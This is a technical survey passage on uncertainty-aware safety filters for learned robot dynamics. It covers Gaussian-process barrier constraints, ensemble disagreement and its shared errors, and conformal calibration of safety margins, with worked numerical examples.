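A fixed bound has to cover the state where the model's error is largest, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere else. A *Gaussian process* estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate at each point, so the margin can shrink where there are data. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of smooth functions. A *kernel* k sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related, usually more closely for nearby inputs.

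Castañeda and colleagues use one to learn the error in the barrier condition. Let Δ(s, a) be the true rate of change of h minus the rate that the engineering model predicts. This is a single number for each state and action, so it is easier to learn than the full dynamics. Each measurement compares two consecutive values of h:

z = [h(t + Δt) − h(t)] / Δt − predicted rate.

Given N such measurements, the Gaussian process predicts the error at a new input with

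mean = **z**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**

variance = k₀ − **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**k**.

The vector **z** holds the measurements, and σₙ² is the noise variance. K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and **k** holds those between the new input and the measured ones. Without data, the predictive variance is k₀, the kernel value of the new input with itself. Measurements near the new input reduce it, and it returns to k₀ far from all measurements.

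The true error is linear in the action apart from a constant, because it consists of a drift error and a sensitivity error for each action component. Castañeda and colleagues build this into the kernel. With y = (1, a) as before, they use

k = y₁k₁y₁′ + y₂k₂y₂′ + …,

where y and y′ belong to the two inputs and each kᵢ compares only their states. The drift error and each sensitivity error thus have their own kernel. The mean is then linear in the action and the variance is quadratic:

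m(s, a) = b(s)·y, and σ(s, a)² = yᵀC(s)y.

The vector b(s) and the matrix C(s) come from the data. The standard deviation σ is the length of a vector that depends linearly on the action, so the constraint is again a second-order cone constraint. With a general kernel, the program might not be convex.

### The confidence bound and its assumptions

The safety constraint uses the lower end of a confidence interval:

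predicted rate + m(s, a) − βσ(s, a) + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

A theorem guarantees that the true error lies within βσ of the mean, for all states and all actions in a bounded set at once, with probability at least 1 − ρ. The multiplier is

β = √(2B² + 300 γ ln³((N + 1)/ρ)),

where B limits how strongly the error function can vary as measured by the kernel, and γ is the most information that N + 1 measurements could provide about it.

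The guarantee holds only if the kernel suits the true error function and the engineers know B in advance, even though they don't know the function. The measurement noise must also have zero mean and a known bound. Castañeda and colleagues also assume that the controller measures the state exactly and that the barrier function, which they design with the engineering model, is valid for the real machine.

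The formula gives very wide margins. For 189 measurements, ρ = 0.05 and a γ of only 1, β is already about 410. Engineers commonly use a multiplier of 2 or 3 instead, but the theorem does not cover that choice.

The complete program minimises the size of the action subject to the safety constraint and a similar constraint that drives the system toward its target. Only the target constraint has a slack variable, so feasibility depends only on the safety constraint. A safety layer could instead minimise the distance to the policy's action without changing the feasibility analysis.

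### When a safe direction exists

For a given state, the safety constraint has the form

‖Qa + q₀‖ ≤ p·a + p₀.

The right-hand side is the predicted surplus, the amount by which the mean prediction satisfies the barrier condition. It equals p₀ at zero action and changes by p per unit of action. The left-hand side is β times the standard deviation, so the constraint holds when the predicted surplus is at least that large.

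Castañeda and colleagues prove that an action exists if, in some direction, each unit of action adds more predicted surplus than uncertainty. For a unit vector d, this means

p·d > ‖Qd‖.

A large enough action in that direction satisfies the constraint from any starting point. The controller can check whether such a direction exists by computing the smallest eigenvalue of F = QᵀQ − ppᵀ, which is negative exactly when one does. If the action has only one component, this condition holds when the confidence interval for the action's effect excludes zero.

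If the smallest eigenvalue is positive, uncertainty grows at least as fast as surplus in every direction. The allowed actions, if there are any, form a bounded region such as an ellipse. An action then exists only if both

(p₀, p) C⁻¹ (p₀, p)ᵀ ≥ β²

and

p₀ − p·F⁻¹(Qᵀq₀ − p₀p) ≥ 0.

The first condition requires the predictions to be large compared with their uncertainty. The second rules out solutions of the squared inequality that have a negative surplus. A similar test applies in the borderline case where an eigenvalue is zero.

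The warehouse vehicle shows how this works. Suppose it is moving at 2 metres per second on the edge of the safe set of the 1.8-second barrier, and let the action a be the braking in metres per second squared. The predicted surplus is 1.8a − 2, so without uncertainty the filter brakes at 1.11. Now suppose that β standard deviations are 0.2 for the drift and 0.6 for the effect of each unit of braking, and that the two errors are independent. The constraint becomes

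√(0.2² + (0.6a)²) ≤ 1.8a − 2,

and the smallest solution is 1.68. If the uncertainty per unit rises from 0.6 to 1.5, a solution still exists, but it needs braking of 6.7. At 1.8 or more, there is none.

The theorem assumes that actions can be as large as necessary. If the brakes deliver at most 2 metres per second squared, the filter in this example leaves no action once the uncertainty per unit exceeds 0.79, well below the level at which the theorem's condition fails. The confidence bound also holds only for actions in a bounded set, so it may not cover the very large action that the existence proof relies on.

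Feasibility also depends on which actions the data contain. If the layer always chose the same action in a certain state, the data cannot separate drift from sensitivity to the action there. The uncertainty then grows quickly as the action moves away from the recorded one, and if safety requires a much stronger correction, the filter may find no action it can certify as safe.

### The cruise-control test

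In 2021, Castañeda and colleagues tested the method on the simulated car described earlier under scale errors. The car had twice the mass its model assumed. Its target speed was 24 metres per second, and the car ahead was moving at 14.

The uncorrected run, which broke the distance rule after about 7 seconds, supplied the data for the first Gaussian process. The car then drove with the new filter until the program had no solution, and the data from that run went into the next Gaussian process. The region where the filter could find an action grew with each episode. After 7 episodes and 189 data points, the car completed the run without violating the rule and behaved much like a car whose controller had the true model. Each step averaged 7.4 milliseconds on a laptop, with a standard deviation of 4.2 milliseconds.

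Whenever an episode with the new filter ended early, the program had become infeasible before the car became unsafe. This is the right order, but Castañeda and colleagues could end the run because it was a simulation. A real car would still be moving, with no certified action to take. The data collection also began with a deliberate violation, which would be unacceptable on a road. The test involved only one action and two state variables, so it is weak evidence about robots with many joints.

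### Later Gaussian-process filters

Mestres and Cortes (2023), in *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty*, ask how large the errors can be before no single action both keeps the system safe and moves it toward its target. This can happen even when a safe action and a stabilising action each exist. Castañeda and colleagues avoid the conflict by relaxing the target constraint, but then the system is no longer guaranteed to reach its target.

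Suppose some action no longer than B satisfies the true barrier condition with an amount S to spare, and the barrier function is known exactly. The robust safety constraint is then certain to have a solution if

‖∇h‖ (e_f + e_g B) < S/2,

where e_f and e_g bound the errors in the drift and in the effect of the action. A similar inequality ensures that the same action also makes progress toward the target. The factor of one half appears because the error counts twice. It can make the prediction worse than the truth, and the filter then subtracts a margin for it as well. A system that needs strong actions to stay safe can therefore tolerate less error in their effect.

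The action affects many barriers only indirectly. For example, if it sets a vehicle's acceleration, it changes the distance to the wall only through the speed. *High-order* barrier functions handle this by constraining the second or a later derivative of h. Aali and Liu (2024) extend the method of Castañeda and colleagues to such barriers in *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes*. They show that the model errors in the successive derivatives combine into one added term only if each α in the construction is a constant times its input. A single Gaussian process can then learn that term.

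Acceleration is harder to measure, because calculating it from position readings means taking differences twice, which amplifies sensor noise. With a position error of 1 millimetre and readings every 0.1 seconds, the estimated acceleration has an error of about 0.24 metres per second squared. A noisier estimate requires wider margins or more data.

The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of data points, so a machine cannot keep everything it measures. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, keep 100 points and replace one every millisecond. Half of the points describe the current neighbourhood and half preserve the model elsewhere. When a new point arrives, the local point with the least influence on the current prediction moves to the other half, where it replaces the most redundant point. With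 an update rule, the computation grows with the square of the number of points instead of the cube.

The unknown term depends on the state but not on the action, like the effect of a slope or air resistance. The margin is therefore the same for every action, and the filter still has a closed-form solution. Because of this assumption, the method does not cover uncertainty about the actuators.

In one simulation, a ground robot drove between four obstacles on a 30-degree slope that its model did not include. Gutierrez and Hoagg compared updating both the filter and the steering controller with updating only one of them. The robot satisfied all its constraints in every case, but it reached its goals only when both were updated. When the filter kept its initial estimate and bound, it stayed active for the whole run and the motors never followed the intended commands.

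This happens because the initial bound is far too wide. With the paper's settings, it allows for an unknown acceleration of about 1,000 metres per second squared, while the real slope and friction cause at most about 5. The filter could still find an action because the simulation didn't limit its corrections. Real motors have limited force, so a bound about 200 times too wide would probably have left it no action.

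### What to do when no action qualifies

Adding a slack variable to the barrier condition, as Cheng and colleagues do, ensures that the layer always returns an action. If the constraint is robust, the slack first uses up the margin for model error, so an action that satisfies only the relaxed constraint may still be safe under the true model.

However, minimising the slack can produce a bad action if the action's effect is very uncertain. Suppose the vehicle on the edge of its safe set has an uncertainty of 2 per unit of braking, more than the predicted effect of 1.8. Each extra unit of braking then adds more uncertainty than predicted surplus, and the slack is smallest at a braking of only 0.21 metres per second squared. The vehicle would barely brake as it approached the wall, because the set of models includes some in which the brakes speed it up. With an uncertainty of 1.5, the same calculation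 gives full braking. Engineers can avoid such bad actions by excluding impossible models. In the tool-tray example, the range of masses excludes them, so pulling harder always has an effect in the right direction.

Gutierrez and Hoagg multiply the slack by the barrier function instead of adding it:

rate of change of h + α(h) + slack × h ≥ 0.

Well inside the safe set, the slack lets the system approach the edge faster than α allows. At the edge, h is zero, so the slack has no effect and can never permit a crossing. For the same reason, it cannot provide a feasible action there if the actuators are too weak or the margin is too wide.

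A backup controller takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have checked separately, such as full braking. Its safety should not depend on the learned model whose uncertainty caused the problem. It must also take over early enough. If engineers trust the brakes to deliver at least 1.6 metres per second squared, a vehicle moving at 4 metres per second must start braking while it still has at least 5 metres to stop. The robust program fails only at 3 metres, which is too late to start braking. Yun and colleagues avoid this delay by using their backup policy to check in advance, provided the dynamics are known.

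The controller can compute the eigenvalue from the feasibility theorem before it solves the program, so the eigenvalue could serve as an early warning. If it approaches zero, the data barely support any strong correction, and the machine could slow down or collect more data while the program still has a solution. Castañeda and colleagues suggest using the eigenvalue to select training data as the system runs.

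Stopping the machine is the simplest response, and for a slow robot arm, cutting the power and engaging the brakes may be enough. A car in fast traffic needs time and distance to stop, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall.

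## Can an ensemble of models tell when a prediction is unreliable?

A Gaussian process estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, but it requires too much computation to handle the millions of records that a complex robot can produce. Neural networks can learn from that much data, but a single network's prediction doesn't show whether its training data contained a thousand similar records or none. Engineers therefore often train an *ensemble*, a group of networks with the same task, and compare their predictions.

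The members differ because each starts from different random weights and is trained on the records in a different order. Engineers can also give each member its own random sample of the records, a method called *bootstrapping*. The members' predictions agree where data are plentiful, because every member has to fit the same records. Where data are sparse, training only partly determines the outputs, so the predictions can differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the variance of an ensemble's predictions as a good indicator of epistemic uncertainty.

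### Every member's constraint, or a multiple of the spread

One way to use an ensemble is to require an action to be safe according to every member. With K members, each with its own learned drift b̂ₖ and sensitivity ĝₖ, the layer solves

minimise ½‖a − μ(s)‖² over a, subject to c̄(s) + b̂ₖ(s) + ĝₖ(s)·a ≤ C for k = 1, …, K.

Each member adds one linear inequality, so the problem is still a quadratic program that a standard solver handles quickly. An action that satisfies all K inequalities is also safe under any weighted average of the members. The layer therefore performs a robust projection whose uncertainty set consists of these weighted averages.

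The other way is to add a multiple κ of the spread to the average prediction:

m(s, a) + κσ(s, a) ≤ C.

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' predicted signals. Since every prediction is linear in the action apart from a constant, this is a second-order cone constraint, like the Gaussian-process bound.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle is at 9.2 metres with a limit of 9.5, and five ensemble members have learned sensitivities of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, with no drift. The average sensitivity would allow a speed of up to 3 metres per second. Requiring every member's constraint to hold lowers this to 2.5, while adding two standard deviations to the average sensitivity instead lowers it to 2.34.

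In an ensemble of K members, no member's prediction can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the mean. With five members and κ = 2, the spread rule is therefore always at least as strict as the every-member rule. In a larger ensemble, a single outlier can make the every-member rule much stricter than the spread rule. If the signal is already over the limit and two members disagree about the sign of a single action's effect, the every-member rule allows no action.

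Assume, optimistically, that the true system behaves like one more random member of the ensemble. With only five members, the true signal for an action chosen in advance would still be higher than every prediction one time in six, because each of the six values is equally likely to be the highest. With ten members, it would be one time in eleven. The true rate could be higher because the layer uses the members to choose its action.

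### Predicted noise and disagreement

Many ensembles use probabilistic networks, which predict a standard deviation as well as a mean. This *noise term* describes how much the result varies when the same action is repeated in the same state, so it is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement between the means is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The standard formula, which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use as the starting point for a critique, adds the two as variances:

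total variance = average of the members' noise variances + variance of the members' means.

Suppose two members predict changes of 0.1 and 0.5 in the signal, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average noise is 0.05. The two means lie 0.2 on either side of their average of 0.3, so the combined standard deviation is

√(0.05² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.21.

Suppose the signal can rise by 0.45 before it reaches the limit. With a margin of two average noise terms, the predicted rise plus the margin is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the layer allows the action, even though one of the ensemble's two members predicts a rise of 0.5, which is over the limit. With a margin of two combined standard deviations, the total is 0.71, so the layer rejects the action.

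### CAPSULE

In April 2026, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) presented a barrier filter called *CAPSULE* for robots with unknown dynamics. Its ensemble learns from one million recorded transitions before policy training begins. Each member predicts the change in the state as a drift plus a term linear in the action, together with a noise term σₖ(s). The filter averages the drifts, the action effects and the noise terms over the members, and then requires

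h(s + f̄(s) + Ḡ(s)a − p σ̄(s)) ≥ (1 − η) h(s) − ε,

where f̄ is the average drift, Ḡ the average effect of the action, σ̄ the average noise, p the width of the chosen confidence interval and ε the slack.

As written, the formula leaves out the disagreement between the members, although Narava and colleagues write that it captures the total uncertainty in the model. In the two-member example, it would use 0.05 instead of 0.21. The noise term also depends only on the state, because they found that making it depend on the action gave poor estimates from limited data. The margin is therefore the same for small and large actions, even though an error in the learned effect of an action grows with the size of the action.

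The formula also subtracts the noise from the predicted state, which is cautious only if a lower state is less safe. In the experiments, the robots had to stay below a speed limit, so the natural barrier function is the limit minus the speed. With a limit of 2 metres per second, a predicted speed of 1.95 and a margin of 0.1, the formula would give a speed of 1.85, when the cautious value is 2.05. Narava and colleagues do not give the barrier function they used, and their code may handle the sign differently.

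The experiments tested the filter on three simulated robots in MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and the running HalfCheetah. Each method trained for one million steps with five random seeds. The three competing methods (TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS) limit the expected total cost of an episode, here to zero. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on the Hopper, far fewer than its competitors on the Walker, and fewer on the HalfCheetah, where every method had many because episodes did not end after a violation. Its rewards were comparable to those of most competitors, though TRPO-Lag got higher rewards on the Hopper and Walker, with many more violations.

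These results are encouraging for models that are linear in the action, given that a linear safety layer had made legged robots less safe in GUARD. CAPSULE's model includes drift, and speed gives earlier warning than GUARD's hazard cost. The model's loss during training was also close to that of a fully nonlinear ensemble.

The experiments do not show whether the uncertainty margin helped. They included no version of the filter with p = 0, with a single network, or with a margin based on disagreement. The filter also had a second network that learned to imitate its past corrections, and a million transitions of earlier data that the competing methods did not use. Any of these could explain the lower number of violations.

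### Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification

An earlier design accounts for both noise and disagreement. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, use five probabilistic networks to plan several steps ahead. For each network, the plan starts at the measured state. The next state is represented by an ellipsoid centred on the network's mean prediction, with its extent set by the network's noise term. At each further step, the method carries the ellipsoid forward through a linear approximation of the dynamics and enlarges it by the newly predicted noise. This series of ellipsoids is called a *tube*. A simple feedback rule keeps the tube from growing too quickly by steering the system back toward the plan.

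The method looks for one sequence of actions that keeps all five tubes inside the limits and ends each in a *terminal set*, a region from which the system is believed to be able to stay safe. Among these sequences, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. Noise widens each tube, and disagreement between the models moves the tubes apart. If any tube cannot satisfy the constraints, the problem is infeasible.

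In that case, the machine follows the rest of its previous plan. If the solver fails for as many consecutive steps as the plan contains, heavy penalties replace the constraints. The terminal set grows during training as the solver finds plans from more states. The initial data can come entirely from a slow but safe controller. Gronauer and colleagues used 8,000 steps per task, which is less than three minutes at 50 steps per second.

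The experiments used a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, a two-link arm and a drone, with five random seeds each. Even without any engineering model, the method had significantly fewer violations overall than the competing methods, but received slightly less reward than the best of them. The standard safety layer of Dalal and colleagues performed comparably only on the drone, even though its training data deliberately included violations. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the standard layer also differs in looking only one step ahead.

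A separate test on the pendulum covered 54 combinations of settings, with ensembles of one, three and five networks. On average, larger ensembles had fewer violations. They were also more cautious, because a single network that deviates from the others can rule out safe actions.

Adding a physics model made a bigger difference. Gronauer and colleagues gave every network the same physics model, with parameters off by 20%, and let each network learn the rest. Violations fell by about a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone, without loss of reward. Even a rough model leaves the networks less to learn, which matters most in states with little data.

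In most cases, the solver failed to find a plan in 0% to 2% of steps. In the worst case, on the two-link arm, it failed in about 39% of steps, so the arm spent much of its time following old plans or operating under softened constraints.

The method is also far too slow for most machines. On one core of a laptop-class processor, choosing each action for the pendulum took 89 milliseconds with one network, 872 with five and 1,943 with ten. A controller running at 50 steps per second has only 20 milliseconds per action. Longer plans and larger networks take even more time. With five networks, a 12-step plan took almost 15 seconds, and widening each hidden layer from 20 units to 100 raised the time for a five-step plan to 26 seconds. Most of this time is spent planning through nonlinear networks. A one-step linear layer with five members would only need to solve a small quadratic program.

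### Disagreement as a warning of unfamiliar situations

An ensemble can also flag unreliable predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for robots that work from camera images. A *world model* compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that never appeared in the training data. The model then predicts that the car has jumped to a safe, familiar place, so a check on the predicted state alone would find nothing unusual.

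The filter therefore checks the current state and action together. Five or ten small networks, separate from the world model, each predict a mean and a noise term for the next latent state. Seo and colleagues use the *Jensen–Rényi divergence* to measure how much the networks disagree. It is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If all the networks make the same prediction, the divergence is zero, however noisy that prediction is.

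For the two members that predict 0.1 and 0.5 with a noise of 0.05, the divergence is 0.69, almost exactly the maximum for two members. If the noise were 0.5, the divergence would be only 0.08, because the 0.4 gap between the means would be smaller than the noise.

Seo and colleagues set the alarm threshold using recorded runs held out of training. They find the 95th percentile of the disagreement values in each run, then choose a threshold that is at or above this percentile for about 95% of the runs. This method, a form of conformal prediction, limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

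Any action whose disagreement is above the threshold counts as a failure, just like a collision. Reinforcement learning then uses only the world model's predictions to train a fallback policy to avoid both kinds of failure, and a score that estimates whether the policy can still avoid them. The filter switches to the fallback policy if the disagreement is too high or the score is too low. Unlike a projection layer, it does not search for the closest safe action.

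Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures, and the correct answer for every state was known. The filter was sensitive to the threshold:

| Threshold | Safe states flagged as unsafe | Unsafe states passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 15% | 3% |
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
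| Raised by 0.3 | 1% | 56% |

In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle, and the data included 50 random runs, a few of which ended in failure. The filter passed 30% of unsafe states as safe without the disagreement alarm and 5% with it. From 181 difficult starting positions, the alarm raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starting positions, the share was almost the same with the alarm (97%) as without it (98%). The alarm was useful mainly where the training data had gaps, and with 500 or more random runs in the data, the filter was equally accurate with and without it.

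In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With Jensen–Rényi alarm | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
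| With plain-spread alarm | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Using the plain spread of the members' means led to slightly fewer failures, but more than a quarter of the attempts ran out of time. Seo and colleagues attribute this caution to randomness in the task, which also increases the plain spread. With the better measure, one attempt in five still failed.

Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse on a real robot playing Jenga. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the ensemble's alarm and in 82% with a filter for known failures only. Since all the sequences were dangerous, the test provides little information about false alarms. They also warn that the world model can be wrong in situations that count as familiar, where the ensemble gives no alarm.

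### Why all the members can be wrong

The error of member k at a given action has two parts:

eₖ = B + dₖ,

where B is the average error of all the members and dₖ is the rest. The spread measures only the dₖ. If B is 0.2 and the dₖ are all close to zero, the members agree almost perfectly and the signal ends up 0.2 higher than any of them predicted.

One source of shared error is the data. If the records contain almost nothing from the sloping last half metre before the wall, every member may treat the floor as flat. Jiménez and colleagues point out that training all members on the same records captures the randomness of training but not how much the predictions would change with different records. They trained models on 20 separate data sets, with ten random starts each, and found more variation than an ordinary ten-member ensemble had indicated. Bootstrapping also underestimated the variation.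 *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), however, found that the randomness of training appears to account for most epistemic uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles often work well. Even so, the spread among members does not measure errors that they all share.

The members also usually share an architecture, so in the earlier braking example, five piecewise linear networks would extend nearly the same slope and overestimate the brakes by nearly the same amount. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured this effect on a simple curve, the inverse square of a distance. At distances outside the training range, the members' disagreement was 0.09 times their error. A margin based on disagreement would have needed a multiplier of about 11 to cover that error, and nothing in the members' agreement indicated this.

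The problem also occurs in engineering models. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Their average error was only about 3%, but nine of the ten were wrong in the same way. In one test crash, a band of two standard deviations contained the true value only 5% of the time, compared with about 95% for well-calibrated normal errors.

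When every member of an ensemble is linear, the members make errors that more data cannot remove. In the earlier example with the signal 0.5 + a + 0.3a² and a limit of 1, every linear member trained on symmetric actions would approve nearly the same unsafe action. More records would make the members agree more closely but would not make them more accurate. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) showed the same effect in classification, where an ensemble that could not represent the true pattern became highly confident in wrong answers when trained on a large dataset.

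The noise term can help here because, as Jiménez and colleagues show, the learned noise variance includes the squared error when a network's mean prediction is wrong on its training data. This can be useful for a safety margin, although they treat it as a flaw because it makes a lack of knowledge look like randomness. In the curved example, with actions spread evenly between −1 and 1, the learned noise would be about 0.13 even though the system has no randomness. Subtracting that from the limit reduces the action to about 0.37 and the true signal to 0.91, which is safe. A noise-based margin like CAPSULE's can therefore cover some shared errors where there are data. Disagreement is more useful where data are missing, since the noise term there is itself an extrapolation.

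### Tests for shared errors

The most direct test is to compare predictions with what happens. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, applied the same actions from the same starting states to several world models and to the simulated robots they were meant to predict. For three versions of one model, the predicted effects of actions on a running robot's speed were less accurate than predicting no effect.

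Vakalis also checked whether disagreement was higher where errors were larger. In an ensemble of five models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.68 for actions similar to those of a trained policy and 0.03 for random actions. In two other families of models, it was 0.78 and 0.42. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning close to the training data and useless farther away. A high rank correlation means that larger errors tend to come with more disagreement, but it doesn't show that errors will stay within a given multiple of the spread in predictions.

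For a safety layer, engineers can reset a simulator to states near the constraint limit and try actions both weaker and stronger than the correction. They can then count how often every ensemble member predicts a safe result but the action violates the constraint. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of comparisons in which two classifiers make the same wrong prediction.

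Engineers can test extrapolation without a simulator by leaving a range of speeds out of the training data. For example, they could train the ensemble on records below 3 metres per second and check whether the spread of its predictions covers its errors between 3 and 4. Randomly chosen test records would not test extrapolation, because the training data would contain similar speeds.

Adding a different kind of model can reveal errors that come from a shared architecture. *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (2025) combined neural networks with decision trees to classify the state of the plasma in a fusion experiment. When one sensor saturated, the ensemble of a single type of network did worst, while the mixed ensemble still identified the main phases correctly. For a linear safety layer, the added model could be a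 nonlinear network or a rough physics model. If its prediction differs from those of linear members that agree with each other, the linear form may be causing the error. Members of a mixed ensemble can still share gaps in their data, so Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the spread of predictions as a lower bound on the uncertainty and measuring shared errors separately.

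## Can margins be calibrated from errors seen in operation?

After each action, a sensor measures the true signal, which reveals the model's error even if every ensemble member shares it. A machine that issues ten commands a second collects ten such errors a second, so engineers can set the margin from them instead of from the spread of the ensemble's predictions. *Conformal prediction* is a standard way to do this. It works for any model and any distribution of errors, but the past errors must be representative of the next one.

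### A margin from twenty errors

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has recorded these twenty errors in its predicted position, in centimetres and in increasing order:

−11, −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9.

A positive error means the vehicle went farther than predicted. A step is a *miss* if its error is larger than the margin. To get a miss rate of about 10%, engineers use the 19th smallest error, 6 centimetres, as the margin. The layer then keeps the predicted position below 9.44 metres instead of 9.5, so at 9.2 metres it allows a speed of 2.4 metres per second instead of 3.

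The reasoning is a matter of counting. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined order, it is among the lowest 19 with a probability of 19/21, or 90.5%. For n past errors and a target miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a miss rate of 5%, the rank is 20 and the margin is 9 centimetres. For 1%, the rank is 21, but there are only twenty errors, so the method returns an infinite margin. A finite margin at 1% needs at least 99 errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes this standard version, in which the errors must come from records that the model did not train on.

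Many versions rank the errors by absolute value, so stopping 11 centimetres short counts as much as rolling 11 centimetres too far. The 19th smallest error is then 9 centimetres. Only positive errors are dangerous here, so a one-sided ranking gives a smaller margin for the same protection.

### When the policy changes

The counting argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the errors, including the next one, is equally likely. A changing policy breaks this assumption. Suppose the policy learns to drive twice as fast and every error doubles. Three of the twenty errors are now above 6 centimetres instead of one, so the old margin fails three times as often. Changing the margin also affects the errors, because the layer then executes different actions.

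One response is to give recent errors more weight. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does this in a projection-based filter. A network learns the effect of disturbances such as wind during operation, and the margin covers the network's error. With this filter, a 38-gram drone flew around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, without any training beforehand.

An error from k steps ago gets the weight ρᵏ, with ρ below 1. The formula also assigns at least 1 − ρ of the total weight to an infinitely large error. For a miss rate of 5%, ρ must therefore be above 0.95, a memory of more than 20 errors. With a shorter memory, the margin is always infinite. After a sudden change, the old errors still carry most of the weight until enough new ones arrive.

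### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Gibbs and Candès give up exchangeability altogether. Their method, *adaptive conformal inference*, replaces the fixed rate α in the ranking formula with a rate αₜ that changes at every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the margin, and each step without a miss narrows it slightly. With a target of 5% and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.00025, so 19 such steps cancel one miss.

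The method guarantees that, after T steps, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no miss can occur. If αₜ rises above one, the prediction interval becomes empty and the next step must count as a miss. So αₜ stays close to the range from 0 to 1, and in the long run its decreases after misses must balance its increases after other steps.

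With the numbers above, the bound is 191/T. It falls to one percentage point after about 19,100 steps, or 32 minutes at ten steps a second. With a step size of 0.05, this takes 2,000 steps.

A margin that is too large or too small causes trouble in a safety layer. If the margin is infinite, no action can be certified and a fallback has to take over, yet these steps count as successes in the average miss rate. The method can also make the margin too small. It aims for a 5% miss rate rather than *at most* 5%, so it keeps shrinking a working margin until misses occur. A designer can prevent this by never letting the margin fall below zero, which keeps the upper bound on the miss rate and gives up only the lower bound.

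The long-run guarantee also depends only on the update rule and the sequence of misses, so it holds regardless of the model's accuracy. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) therefore keeps the same guarantee even though it changes how the errors and intervals are computed.

Controlling the average miss rate too tightly can make individual steps less reliable. If a margin has a miss probability of exactly 5% at every step, the number of misses over 10,000 independent steps still varies around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. To stay closer to 500 than that, a method must sometimes use a margin that is too wide or too narrow, even when the right one is known. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this loss of reliability begins exactly where the permitted deviation in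 the miss rate shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size is well past that point, and its miss probability keeps fluctuating even when the data distribution never changes.

### An average can hide every intervention

Suppose a layer intervenes on 4% of steps. In 1,000 steps, it corrects 40 actions, while a target miss rate of 5% allows 50 misses. All 40 corrections could therefore fail without the average miss rate exceeding its target. This is plausible because the layer intervenes near the constraint limit, where its model often has the least data.

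Statisticians know this as a selection problem. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), coverage may be far below the nominal rate for cases selected as interesting. Its remedy is to compute the margin only from the errors of selected cases. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) apply this remedy to the adaptive method by updating the threshold only at selected steps. In a two-class example with a target error rate of 10%, the usual method's error rate among the selected cases was well above the target, while theirs stayed close to it.

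For a projection layer, the natural choice is the signed error at corrected actions. With a margin m, an active correction brings the predicted signal to C − m, so

c̄(s′) − C = e(a*) − m.

A miss on a corrected action is a violation, so the miss rate among corrected actions is also their violation rate. Errors in the middle of the warehouse floor aren't linked to violations in this way. Engineers should also include uncorrected actions that the model predicts will end close to the limit, because otherwise they would leave out cases where the safety layer should have intervened but didn't.

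Margins are hard to calibrate from these errors because there are so few of them. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that for a group of n steps, the measured coverage typically differs from its target by about 1/√n, and that no method can improve on this rate. At ten steps a second, a layer that intervenes on 4% of steps makes 24 corrections a minute. If only corrections count towards the 2,000 steps in the earlier bound, collecting them takes 83 minutes. Corrections also come in bursts as the vehicle approaches the wall, and ten similar errors from one approach provide less information than ten errors from separate approaches.

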